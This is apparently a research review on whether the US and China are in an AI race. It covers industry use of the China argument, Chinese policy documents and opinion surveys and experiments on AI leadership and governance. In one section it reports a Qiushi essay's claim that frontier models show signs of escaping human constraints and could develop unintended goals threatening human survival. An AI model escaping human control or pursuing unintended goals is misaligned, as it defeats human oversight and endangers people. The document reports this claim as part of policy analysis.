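Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of frontier AI, examined American and Chinese rhetoric in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, released in May 2025 and published as a book chapter in 2026. His main finding, which Rendall and colleagues quote, is that the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he calls it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. But he disputes that China is acting on this theory.

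Public statements can mislead here, because a government with a secret program would not announce it. The finding is also about who describes AI development as a race, and Americans could in principle be the first to point out a race that Chinese leaders preferred not to mention.

It holds only for a race to superintelligence, since Chinese writers do describe AI as a contest. In *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, an essay on AI and world order, Zhou Li (周力, 2026) wrote that the major countries all see AI as the high ground of future development and are competing fiercely for it. Zhou described a contest over models, electricity and data centers that included European companies, and reported that the gap between Chinese and American models was closing.

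*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, cites Chinese military lawmakers and experts who called AI-enabled weapons "a focal point in major power competition". Beijing officially rejects talk of a new cold war as a smear by American politicians. The paper reviews 62 publications that appeared by 2024, found by searching two academic databases for the phrase "AI cold war", along with documents from governments and think tanks. It traces the phrase to a *Wired* article of October 2018. The search probably favored writers with strong opinions about the phrase and missed many who wrote about an "AI race" instead. The military quotations matter regardless of the sample, but they concern an arms competition, which is different from a race to superintelligence, though an American general might reasonably worry about both.

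### How companies use the China argument

Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors followed the narrative into American politics in *When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), which treats technology companies as power brokers between the two countries. One of the co-authors presented much of the research in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article for a publication that covers AI policy. It draws on testimony, advertisements, company filings and political donations since 2017. Companies and investors invoked China for very different purposes:

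| Year | Who | What they wanted | What they said about China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman of OpenAI | Billions of dollars in government funding | China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook | Few limits on technologies such as facial recognition | American companies would fall behind Chinese ones |
| 2024 | Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm | Defeat of SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests | The bill would "let China take the lead on AI" |
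| 2025 | OpenAI | More data centers, more government use of AI, looser copyright rules | More than 30 mentions in one filing |
| 2025 | American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta | No patchwork of state AI laws | State laws would let China surge ahead |

Altman made his claim to American intelligence officials, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites. One of them later concluded that it "was just being used as a sales pitch."

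Companies have also used the race argument both for and against chip controls. Anthropic invokes China to ask for tighter controls, while Nvidia calls them "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. The US government has changed sides too. Biden's officials tried to keep chips from China partly because they feared it would reach AGI first. Under Trump, the White House adviser David Sacks defined winning as having the world run on American technology, which is a reason to sell more. Since belief in the race can support opposite policies, it cannot by itself explain why a government chose either one.

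It is hard to tell how far AI companies promote the race narrative out of belief and how far out of self-interest. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race framing a "critical asset" for American AI companies because it wins them government patronage. Rendall and colleagues compare it to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and an interest in confrontation exaggerated foreign threats. But an executive can profit from a claim and still believe it. Aschenbrenner, for example, followed *Situational Awareness* by starting a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centers, which he might well have done whether or not he believed what he wrote. A financial interest is a good reason to check a claim, but it doesn't make the claim false.

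Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also financed research centers that helped shape Biden's export controls. The article criticizes the thinking behind those controls, so the funding is not an obvious source of bias. The choice of examples is a bigger problem, because the article collects cases in which companies mentioned China. Readers can't tell from it how often companies relied on arguments about jobs, costs or free speech instead.

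Researchers can reduce this problem by studying a fixed set of texts. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) identified recurring themes in what senators and witnesses said at the US Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings in 2023 and 2024. One theme was "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies are building technology that promotes the country's culture, values and interests. Altman linked this belief to small businesses, and Senator Richard Blumenthal suggested that the use of AI might be protected as free expression. However, senators choose their own witnesses, so the hearings may overstate how common such views are elsewhere.

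### Whether winning requires fewer rules

Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, asks in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* whether the companies' argument would hold up even if there were a race. He calls the idea that a country must give up safety oversight to stay ahead "Regulation Sacrifice". He finds it in both the United States and China, and says it rests on three assumptions.

Abiri disputes that a lead in AI will last, citing a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. He also disputes that rules slow developers down a lot. He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and that environmental standards helped create the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. Finally, he thinks moving faster through deregulation would make countries less safe, because it would make it easier for enemies to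 spread disinformation and build biological weapons, and would lead countries to deploy AGI that they cannot control.

Abiri's third reply is the strongest, because it applies even to a country that wins the race. The first is weaker than it looks, because a small difference in test scores can still represent months of work, and a supporter of racing could take a closing gap as a reason to hurry. The second draws on research about regulation and innovation, much of which, Abiri notes, is about environmental rules. That research may not apply to AI, because carmakers were not competing for a breakthrough that might put the first company to reach it permanently ahead.

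### Whether the argument changed any decisions

These studies can establish who used the China argument and when, but not that it worked. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, as Andreessen Horowitz wanted, but his main objection in the veto message was that the bill covered models based on their size, regardless of how risky their uses were. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws after supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose to China, but the ban did not become law. The argument was used in both cases and may have made no difference to either outcome.

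Private conversations with officials are somewhat better evidence. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation they had with Biden's senior officials "came back to China". Fear of China therefore probably shaped the export controls, but the officials could have got that fear from intelligence reports rather than from executives. In *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*, a recorded Brookings discussion, one participant, Edelman, said that some people in both countries see a race but that it does not motivate most American policy. He thought Americans overuse the idea because it is simple.

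To measure the effect of lobbying, researchers would need internal memos and early drafts, or a set of similar bills, only some of which lobbyists opposed by citing China. Without such evidence, claims about a company's influence are equally hard to check whether they come from the company or its critics.

### What Chinese officials say they want

In a 2025 article for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon. The advisers saw current AI as a promising step toward AGI but probably not enough to reach it. China's leaders had not made AGI a national target, and there was no sign of a crash program like the Manhattan Project. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke concluded that the race to AGI was among American companies.

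Official plans mostly support these studies. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, is about using AI throughout the economy and does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence." The government's economic planners compare AI to the steam engine and electricity. The usual Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, is closer to "general-purpose AI", so an official who uses it may mean AI with many applications.

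The Chinese government's actions are more informative than its words. Because China is short of advanced chips, a serious state program would probably have to take them from companies and pool them. Transformer reports no concerted move to do this. Rendall and colleagues add that neither China nor the United States shows the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons development. It would be odd for a government determined to reach superintelligence first to let its companies publish models as good as Kimi K3.

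Low spending is less convincing evidence that China's aims are modest, because it could also reflect the shortage of money and chips. Zhipu, one of China's leading AI companies, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

Official texts also show that the two governments mean different things by "AI safety". Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, analyzed policy documents from the European Union, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025. They looked for pairs of terms that appear within 15 words of each other more often than chance would predict. If p(x) and p(y) are the shares of passages containing each term, and p(x, y) is the share containing both, the strength of the link is

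$$\frac{\ln\left(\dfrac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}\right)}{-\ln p(x,y)}$$

The score is 0 for terms that occur independently and 1 for terms that always occur together. For example, if two terms each appear in 10 percent of passages, they would appear together in 1 percent by chance. If they appear together in 5 percent, they score 0.54.

The term most closely linked to "safety" was "health" in the European texts (0.52), "robustness" in the American ones (0.38), and "stability" in the Chinese ones (0.24). The Chinese word, *anquan*, means both safety and security. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments are regulating different things under one name, which would make it easy for Washington and Beijing to sign a statement on AI safety without agreeing on much.

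That conclusion is rather strong for a study of word associations, since negotiators can define their terms. The results also depend on which documents the researchers chose. The American ones included President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office. The study is also about regulation, so it provides little evidence about racing. The most central Chinese terms concerned matters such as service providers and the labeling of AI-generated content, and we wouldn't expect labeling rules to mention military programs.

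### Signs that China may be racing after all

Chinese companies' goals are more ambitious than the government's plans. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's main objective. Some now also talk openly about AI that improves itself. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a LessWrong survey of Chinese statements, reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". The writer's impression is that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. If so, they may be working toward something more dangerous than they expect.

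American companies have mostly pursued AGI through larger models and more computing power. But several prominent Chinese scientists, including Andrew Yao, the country's only winner of the Turing Award, think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world. If China took that route, it would look slow by American measures, whether or not it was trying to reach AGI first.

The Chinese government has made competitive moves of its own. Marina Zhang (2026) of the University of Technology Sydney recounts that in April 2026 China's economic planning agency blocked Meta from buying Manus, an AI company that began in China. The government is also trying to produce domestically everything AI needs, from chips to software. It might want this self-sufficiency to prepare for a race, or only to protect itself against further American export controls.

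In a paper for the Hoover Institution, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races already under way, one among a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers, restrained only by money and physical limits. He and Ó hÉigeartaigh disagree less than it seems, because two countries can compete without any rules, as Ferguson says, even if only one of them has companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars to reach AGI.

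On balance, the evidence suggests that China was not in a national race to superintelligence, at least up to the spring of 2026. The evidence against a race among Chinese companies is much weaker, and such a race could also lead to superintelligence, with less government direction. The American government doesn't fit the race narrative perfectly either. Rendall and colleagues point out that a country determined to win above all else would hardly have let Nvidia sell H200 chips to its rival.

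### The *Qiushi* essay

Chinese officials may also be taking superintelligence more seriously than they did in 2025. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic researchers were warning about. On November 16, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a much starker warning. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that humans did not intend and even threaten human survival. Eleven days later, the journal's website republished this part of the essay as *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What practical challenges does global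 AI governance face?").

According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Some Chinese readers also take the phrase for "intelligence explosion" to mean something looser, a "burst" of intelligence.

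The essay also has a diplomatic purpose. It blames unnamed "individual countries" for imposing export controls and forming exclusive clubs outside the United Nations. It cites World Bank figures showing that a few rich countries have 87 percent of large AI models and 91 percent of the industry's venture capital. The essay uses the dangers of AI to argue that other countries should cooperate with China, and this inequality to argue that poorer countries should get more access to AI, but it does not ask anyone to slow down.

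The essay is still significant because one argument against a Chinese race was that Beijing saw AI as an ordinary technology like electricity, which nobody expects to develop its own goals. But belief in an intelligence explosion can support opposite policies. Aschenbrenner took the prospect as a reason to race, and Rendall and colleagues take it as a reason not to. If more Chinese leaders come to share the essay's view, they could become better partners for an agreement or more determined rivals.

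### How a false belief could start a real race

Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race narrative dangerous because Americans who wrongly believe China is racing could cause it to start. Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma shows how this might happen. In the version where a country gains nearly as much from racing alone as from mutual restraint, it should hold back only if it is more than 50 percent confident that its rival will too.

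Suppose the United States and China are each 70 percent confident that the other won't race, so neither does. American companies then persuade Washington that China is racing. Washington's confidence drops to 30 percent, and it speeds up. Beijing had no plan to race, but when it sees Washington speeding up, its own confidence falls and it speeds up too. American officials now have proof that China is racing, and the people who warned them appear to have been right. With Katzke and Futerman's original payoffs, Washington's confidence would have to fall below 11 percent to start this process.

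Parts of the process by which the race narrative could become self-fulfilling are already visible. Paul Triolo's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in The Cairo Review, describes how American policy came to aim at slowing Chinese companies' work on advanced models. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which American controls lead China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan, and Washington responds with harsher controls. At a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, according to Transformer, a Chinese participant complained that the new American AI plan had made it very hard to argue for safety rules in China. The plan opens with the claim that the United States is in a race for global dominance. However, one participant's remark is weak evidence. If the narrative is self-fulfilling, it is also slow to take effect, since Beijing had still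 not pooled its computing power by the spring of 2026, after more than three years of American chip controls.

People who favor racing reasonably reply that China's present intentions are a poor guide to its future ones. Aschenbrenner, who never claimed that China was already racing at full speed, warned that the situation could change quickly "if and when the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] mobilizes". Xi could order companies to pool their chips, and the decision to block the Manus sale suggests that the state is willing to overrule them. Waltz's point that no state can rely on another's good behavior also applies. Chinese developers are only months behind, so they might build a dangerous system for commercial reasons, even if the government has no plan to dominate the world.

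Capabilities matter more than intentions for some decisions, such as how well to protect American computers from Chinese AI. But speeding up because China might mobilize someday gives China a reason to mobilize now. The case for speeding up is strongest if the United States couldn't notice a Chinese mobilization in time. That is doubtful, because a crash program would probably leave traces. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission and guessed that the United States was working on an atomic bomb. A comparable sign today would be Chinese companies ceasing to release their models and research while the government took control of their chips. Companies might also stop publishing to make more money, so government control of the chips would be the better clue.

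## Surveys and survey experiments on China, the United States and AI

Pollsters have asked people in dozens of countries about China, the United States and AI. Many Americans want their country to lead in AI, but in a 2026 poll most voters preferred stricter rules even if the lead might go to China. The polls therefore only partly support American politicians and executives who talk about a race with China, who often assume that the public wants to win it. In most other countries surveyed, China is now more popular than the United States. It is much less clear that people who like China, or who resent American power, want different AI policies for that reason.

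### How other countries see the two powers

In the spring of 2026, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, surveyed 42,151 adults in 36 countries, not including the United States or China. *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026) reported that China was more popular than the United States in most of these countries, and *Views of China and Xi Are Improving Globally* (Silver, Schulman and colleagues, 2026) put the number at 25. The United States was more popular in six: Israel, Japan, India, South Korea, the Philippines and Poland. In the other five, the two were about equally popular.

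Japan, India and the Philippines have territorial disputes with China, so their preference for the United States fits Walt's theory that states side against the most threatening power. Malaysia also has a dispute with China, in the South China Sea, but 75 percent of Malaysians viewed China favorably and only 19 percent viewed the United States favorably.

China's advantage is recent, mostly because views of the United States have worsened. In 20 countries that Pew has surveyed every year since 2023, the median share of people with a favorable view of the United States fell from 58 to 36 percent, while China's rose from 32 to 46 percent. Confidence in the American president fell further, from 54 percent under Joe Biden in 2023 to 21 percent under Donald Trump in 2026. Confidence in Xi rose from 19 to 31 percent but remained low. If many people are reacting to Trump, opinion could shift again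 when he leaves office.

Schulman and colleagues also asked people in 17 middle-income countries about foreign policy. A median of 75 percent said that the United States interferes in other countries' affairs a great deal or a fair amount, compared with 45 percent for China. For "reliable partner", the figures were 69 percent for China and 49 percent for the United States. People who wanted a counterweight to Washington would probably answer this way, but the researchers did not ask whether China restrains the United States or whether it should.

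In Colombia, 75 percent of people said the United States interferes, and only 30 percent said China does. But Colombians viewed the two countries about equally favorably, and more had confidence in Trump (43 percent) than in Xi (33 percent). People can resent American interference and still doubt that China would help much against it.

People with a good opinion of China do not necessarily approve of its political system. Across the 36 countries, a median of 39 percent thought the US government respected its people's personal freedoms, compared with 26 percent for the Chinese government. Silver and colleagues found that favorable views of China were more common in poorer countries and, in most places, among younger people. Opinion has changed in some rich countries allied with the United States. In Australia, trust in China to act responsibly rose by eight percentage points in a year to 28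 percent, three points below trust in the United States, according to the Lowy Institute's *Trust in China*.

### Who seems to be ahead, and whom people trust

Many people outside China also think it is ahead in AI. In June 2026 the London consultancy Public First released a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. In 11 of them, more people said China was ahead in AI capability and innovation than said the United States was. The exceptions, according to Futurism, were Japan, India, Vietnam and the United States.

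The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* describes a "clear majority" for China in each of the 11 countries. That is probably too strong, because the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China's AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* puts the share in Canada, Britain and France at 40 percent or more, which may be a plurality and not a majority. Respondents who think China is ahead are wrong about the most capable models, since the Chinese ones are still some months behind.

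Public First found that people trusted models from their own country most. Among foreign suppliers, Japan ranked first, just ahead of the United States, while China drew both strong trust and strong distrust. Most of the 19 percent of non-Americans who said they did not trust American models were still using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, so these answers are a poor guide to what people use. More than three quarters of all respondents thought it important to keep their data in their own country, which suggests they are more interested in independence from both powers than in choosing between them.

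GZERO Media (2026) reports that just over a third of survey respondents named AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, more than named geopolitical rivalries.

In early 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *How People Around the World View AI*, reported that a median of 55 percent trusted their own country, 53 percent the European Union, 37 percent the United States and 27 percent China. Trust in China varied widely by country. More people trusted China than the United States in Indonesia (64 percent to 54 percent) and Mexico (38 to 24), but fewer did in Poland (13 to 37) and Japan (7 to 41).

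These interviews took place before most of the fall in America's reputation, so the gap may have narrowed since. It is also hard to know what people meant by trust. A Mexican might trust China to regulate AI because its government tightly controls companies, without trusting it to respect anyone else's interests.

### What Americans want from AI leadership

Americans still have a low opinion of China, with only 27 percent viewing it favorably in the spring of 2026. Their views on AI leadership depend a good deal on what they are asked. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports on a June survey of 3,488 adults. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) draws on a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 adults. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) describes an April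 2026 poll in which the polling company Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between two goals.

| Source | What respondents considered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Which country is more advanced in developing AI | China 36%, United States 12%, equal 18%, not sure 33% |
| Pew Research Center | How important it is for the United States to lead | Extremely or very 43%, somewhat 34%, not too or not at all 22% |
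| RAND | The same, on a scale from 0 to 10 | 72% chose 6 or higher, 37% chose 10 |
| Swartz | Stricter AI rules, even if the lead might pass to China | A majority chose stricter rules |

Pew's figure of 43 percent for the importance of leading and RAND's 72 percent differ mostly because they use different cut-offs. Adding the people who told Pew that leadership was "somewhat" important raises its figure to 77 percent, close to RAND's. RAND's figure includes people who chose 6 on a scale of 10, who probably do not consider leadership crucial, so its title is a little stronger than its evidence.

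RAND asked about leading in AI without mentioning a tradeoff, while Change Research included one. Most people will say that a good thing is important when it seems to require no sacrifice. RAND concludes that the public agrees with the White House that AI is a contest America must win, but its survey cannot show what Americans would give up to win. The Change Research poll suggests they would not give up safety rules. Even among Republicans, more people supported stricter regulation than opposed it when they had to weigh it against America's lead.

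A Change Research survey in March 2025 found that a majority of voters wanted to keep America's lead and slow down Chinese AI, and that a majority also wanted stricter rules at home even if American companies became less competitive. Because both were majorities of the same sample, some voters must have held both views. If each had been 60 percent, for example, at least 20 percent would have held both.

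The Change Research question may still make safety look more popular than it would be in a real dispute. Respondents were told only that China might take the lead, and an uncertain loss is easier to accept than a definite one. They would probably answer differently if the question described what China's armed forces could do with better AI. People who already think China is ahead may also feel that the United States has no lead to lose.

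Other polls support the general pattern, though some of their sponsors have an interest in the result. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones 2026) reports on a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of artists' organizations that wants limits on AI. Time covered a 2024 poll of 1,040 voters in which 63 percent wanted to make it illegal to export powerful models to potential adversaries such as China, and 14 percent disagreed. Most of them also favored developing AI with guardrails over letting companies develop it as they like. Regulating AI at home while keeping powerful models from adversaries is closer to Amodei's position than to an unrestricted race or a partnership with Beijing.

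### Whether fear of falling behind explains support for leading

In Pew's June survey, the groups more likely to see China as ahead were less likely to consider American leadership extremely or very important.

| Group | China is more advanced (%) | US leadership is extremely or very important (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans and those leaning Republican | 30 | 54 |
| Democrats and those leaning Democratic | 43 | 34 |
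| Men | 31 | 50 |
| Women | 41 | 36 |

This counts against the idea that Americans want to race because they fear losing, but it does not refute it. Within each party, people who think China is ahead might still care most about leading. Trump has also made AI dominance a goal of his presidency, which gives Republicans a reason to support it and Democrats a reason not to. The gap between age groups is even larger than the gap between parties: 26 percent of Americans under 30 considered leadership extremely or very important, compared with 56 percent of those aged 65 and over.

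RAND's researchers found that respondents who knew more about AI placed more importance on American leadership but were no more or less worried about China leading. RAND infers that the worry comes from people's general view of China rather than from their beliefs about AI. If so, better information about AI would do little to reduce it, though better relations with China might.

Polls disagree about which country Americans think is ahead. In the Public First poll, 51 percent put the United States first and 24 percent put China first, while Pew got almost the opposite result in the same month. Pew let people answer that the countries were equal or that they were not sure, and half of them did. Those options could explain why so few chose the United States, but they should have lowered China's share too, and it was higher in Pew's survey. The polls also used different wording, since Public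 First asked about "capability and innovation", and they may have reached different kinds of people. Either poll alone is weak evidence that Americans feel they are losing or winning.

ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse* reports that only 5 percent of Americans in a 2026 Annenberg Public Policy Center survey thought AI would improve relations with China. But people can expect more rivalry without wanting their government to contribute to it.

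### Opinion in China

Neither Pew's 2026 survey of global opinion nor the Public First poll included China. One of the few detailed public surveys in China is Corvino and Li's *Survey* (2024), which covered 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities in April 2024. Many graduates of these universities go on to influential jobs. Corvino and Li recruited the students through each university's members-only online forums and paid them a few yuan to take part.

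Eighty percent of the students thought AI would do more good than harm, and 85 percent thought the Chinese government should regulate it. Forty-three percent opposed a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems, while 35 percent favored one. In American polls in 2023, between 51 and 61 percent favored a pause.

Most of the students also saw a need for cooperation with the United States. About 61 percent disagreed that AI would be developed safely without it, and 26 percent agreed. These answers were predictions and don't show what the students thought China should do. A student could think cooperation was necessary for safety, expect it to fail, and still want China to press ahead.

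Corvino and Li warn that their results do not represent China as a whole, and that people in an authoritarian country may give answers they consider safe. The survey was anonymous, but students had to provide their WeChat IDs to get paid, which may have made some of them cautious. On the most political questions, those about regulation and cooperation, most students gave answers that matched official policy, so it is difficult to tell agreement from caution. The survey also predates DeepSeek's success, which may have made Chinese students more confident that their country could manage alone.

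Corvino and Li asked their questions directly, but researchers can also use methods that make it safer to answer honestly. In a list experiment, one random group sees three harmless statements, and another sees the same three plus a sensitive one. Each person reports only how many statements they agree with. If the first group averages 1.5 and the second 2.1, then about 60 percent agree with the sensitive statement, but nobody has had to admit it.

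A newer study gives Chinese respondents some protection of this kind. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,036 people in China in December 2025, as part of a study of seven countries. Respondents chose between packages of rules that differed in several ways at once, rather than giving an opinion on each issue, so a choice did not reveal which feature had decided it. Chinese respondents preferred national rules to international ones. It is unclear whether they were simply repeating the official line, because Beijing calls for global governance of AI but also insists on national sovereignty. Respondents could therefore have considered either answer safe.

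### Experiments on arms-race messages and international rules

To find out whether talk of a race changes anyone's mind, researchers have to decide at random who hears it, since people who already want to race may pay more attention to such talk. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 2018, and GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes it. (GovAI is the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization.) All the respondents were Americans, and all of them read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read nothing more, while the others read one of three short news articles:

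- A nationalist article quoted a senior security official and argued that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China.
- An article on the risk of war quoted Elon Musk and warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic conflict.
- An article on common humanity gave the same warning, but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

All participants then judged two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the AI arms race." The second was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

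Respondents weakly agreed with both statements. Their two answers were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05, so people who wanted more military AI were about as likely as anyone else to want cooperation. Only the Musk article made much difference, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 percent. The nationalist article did not noticeably increase it.

This is some evidence that a warning about war can weaken support for an arms race, but there are reasons for caution. The Hawking article also warned of war and had no clear effect, so the result may have depended on who was speaking. It could also have been luck. Three articles and two statements make six comparisons, and if each has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and they are independent, the chance of at least one is

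$$1 - 0.95^6 \approx 0.26$$

The experiment is also old. Americans had not yet used ChatGPT, and their opinion of Musk may have changed since.

Everyone read about an arms race at the start, which is a larger limitation for testing the race narrative. The nationalist article may have had little effect because participants had already read its main point in the introduction. The experiment compares different messages about a race, so it cannot show whether hearing about a race at all changes which policies people want.

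Lundgren and Tallberg's more recent experiment concerns international rules rather than a race. They surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals, three pairs each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology companies would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. This design is called a conjoint experiment. If people pick international proposals more often than national ones, the difference must be due to the scope of the rules or to chance, because the other features balance out.

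Safety mattered most to respondents, who chose proposals aimed at safety about 56 percent of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44 percent. The average preference for international rules was only about a quarter as large as this 12-point gap. That preference was strongest for warfare, where one country's AI most obviously endangers others.

In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey experiment, people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international AI rules, Chinese respondents preferred national ones, and Americans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that citizens of leading AI powers are less willing to accept international governance because their countries have more to gain from competing. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not test it, because only the proposals were varied at random and China and the United States differ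 from the other five countries in many ways besides leading in AI.

Americans' lack of a preference suggests that the word "international" does not put most of them off. But the proposals did not mention an AI race or say which countries would take part. An American who pictured an agreement with Britain and Japan might have answered differently about one with China.

### Surveys that measure both attitudes in the same people

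Pollsters rarely ask the same people about both Chinese power and AI policy, which is the main gap in this research. Most claims about a link between the two are inferences from separate surveys. For instance, China may be popular in a country that also favors international AI rules, but the people who like China may not be the ones who want those rules. The evidence is also geographically uneven. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* draws mainly on North America and Europe and warns against assuming that its findings apply elsewhere, but many of the countries where China is most popular are in Asia and Africa.

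A few surveys measure related attitudes in the same people. In all 25 countries that Poushter and colleagues studied, people with a favorable view of China were more likely to trust it to regulate AI. In Turkey, 55 percent of them did, compared with 21 percent of people with an unfavorable view. This is the clearest link on record, but it is not very surprising, because both answers are judgments of China. Part of the link may also reflect a general tendency to trust. In many countries, people who were excited about AI were more likely to trust China to regulate it, and they were generally also more likely to trust the European Union, the United States and their own government to do so.

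The RAND survey allows a more demanding test because Americans also said whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) compares these answers with respondents' concern about China leading in AI, rated from 0 to 10. The statistical model holds constant age, sex, income, and the importance respondents placed on American leadership and on monitoring AI.

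For each extra point of concern about China, the odds of choosing the US government rather than "none of the above" rose by a factor of e to the power of 0.135, or about 14 percent. Over the whole scale, from no concern to the most, the odds rise by a factor of

$$e^{10 \times 0.135} \approx 3.9$$

For private firms, the factor is about 2.9. So Americans who feared Chinese leadership leaned toward their own government and companies, but their concern had no clear effect on whether they chose a multinational partnership.

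Although the public was worried about China, multinational partnerships and partnerships between government and business were the most popular choices after "none of the above". People who placed more importance on American leadership were more likely to choose a multinational partnership over "none of the above". Sargent and colleagues conclude that Americans see AI as a contest between nations but are open to international oversight.

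That conclusion probably goes a little too far. Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as a sign that people had no opinion, but some of these respondents may have distrusted every option. A multinational partnership could also consist only of American allies, which would make it compatible with a race against China. Although the model controls for several factors, it cannot show that fear of China caused the preference for American control, because strong national pride might produce both.

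*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) covers military AI, which is closer to the subject of an arms race. It surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Taiwan and the United States, in January 2026. Respondents judged six military uses of AI, from satellite image analysis to a defense system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. They also said how much they trusted China, Russia and the United States to behave responsibly in the world.

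Trust in China had no clear relationship with support for military AI in any of the nine countries, not even in Taiwan, which China threatens to take by force. In the pooled estimate, each extra point of trust was associated with a change in support of −0.01 on a seven-point scale, with a likely range from −0.03 to 0.02. People who trusted Russia less were more supportive of military AI in Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, and people who trusted the United States more were more supportive in Britain and the United States. These effects were small. An American with complete trust in the United States would score only about a third of a point higher than one with none.

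Beliefs about AI were much more important. Each extra point of belief in its benefits raised support for military AI by 0.45 points. Contrary to Jungherr and colleagues' expectations, people who saw more risk in AI were also slightly more supportive of its military use. One of their explanations is that people who think AI is dangerous may want their own armed forces to have it if they expect other countries to build it. This resembles arms-race reasoning, but the survey did not ask people to explain their answers.

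The result for China is a reason not to assume that attitudes toward Beijing drive attitudes toward AI. But it may understate their influence, because the analysis controls for people's general willingness to use military force, and distrust of China could increase support for military AI by making people more hawkish. Accepting military uses of AI also differs from wanting to develop it faster than a rival.

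None of these surveys asked whether people believe that China restrains the United States, or whether they are glad of it. Trust in China is a poor substitute, because someone can distrust the Chinese government and still value it as a check on Washington. Researchers could test this directly by telling a random half of respondents how China used rare earths to win concessions in 2025, then asking everyone about faster American AI development, access to Chinese models and an agreement between the two countries. They would also have to measure fear of China, since the story might frighten people as well as convince them that China limits American power.

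Such an experiment would not need to be unusually large. Suppose half of the uninformed group supports an agreement and researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point difference, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm. Each group would need about

$$\frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}570 \text{ people}$$

Two groups of that size come to about 3,140 people, fewer than Pew questioned about the AI race in June 2026.

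## What governments have supported and opposed in AI governance

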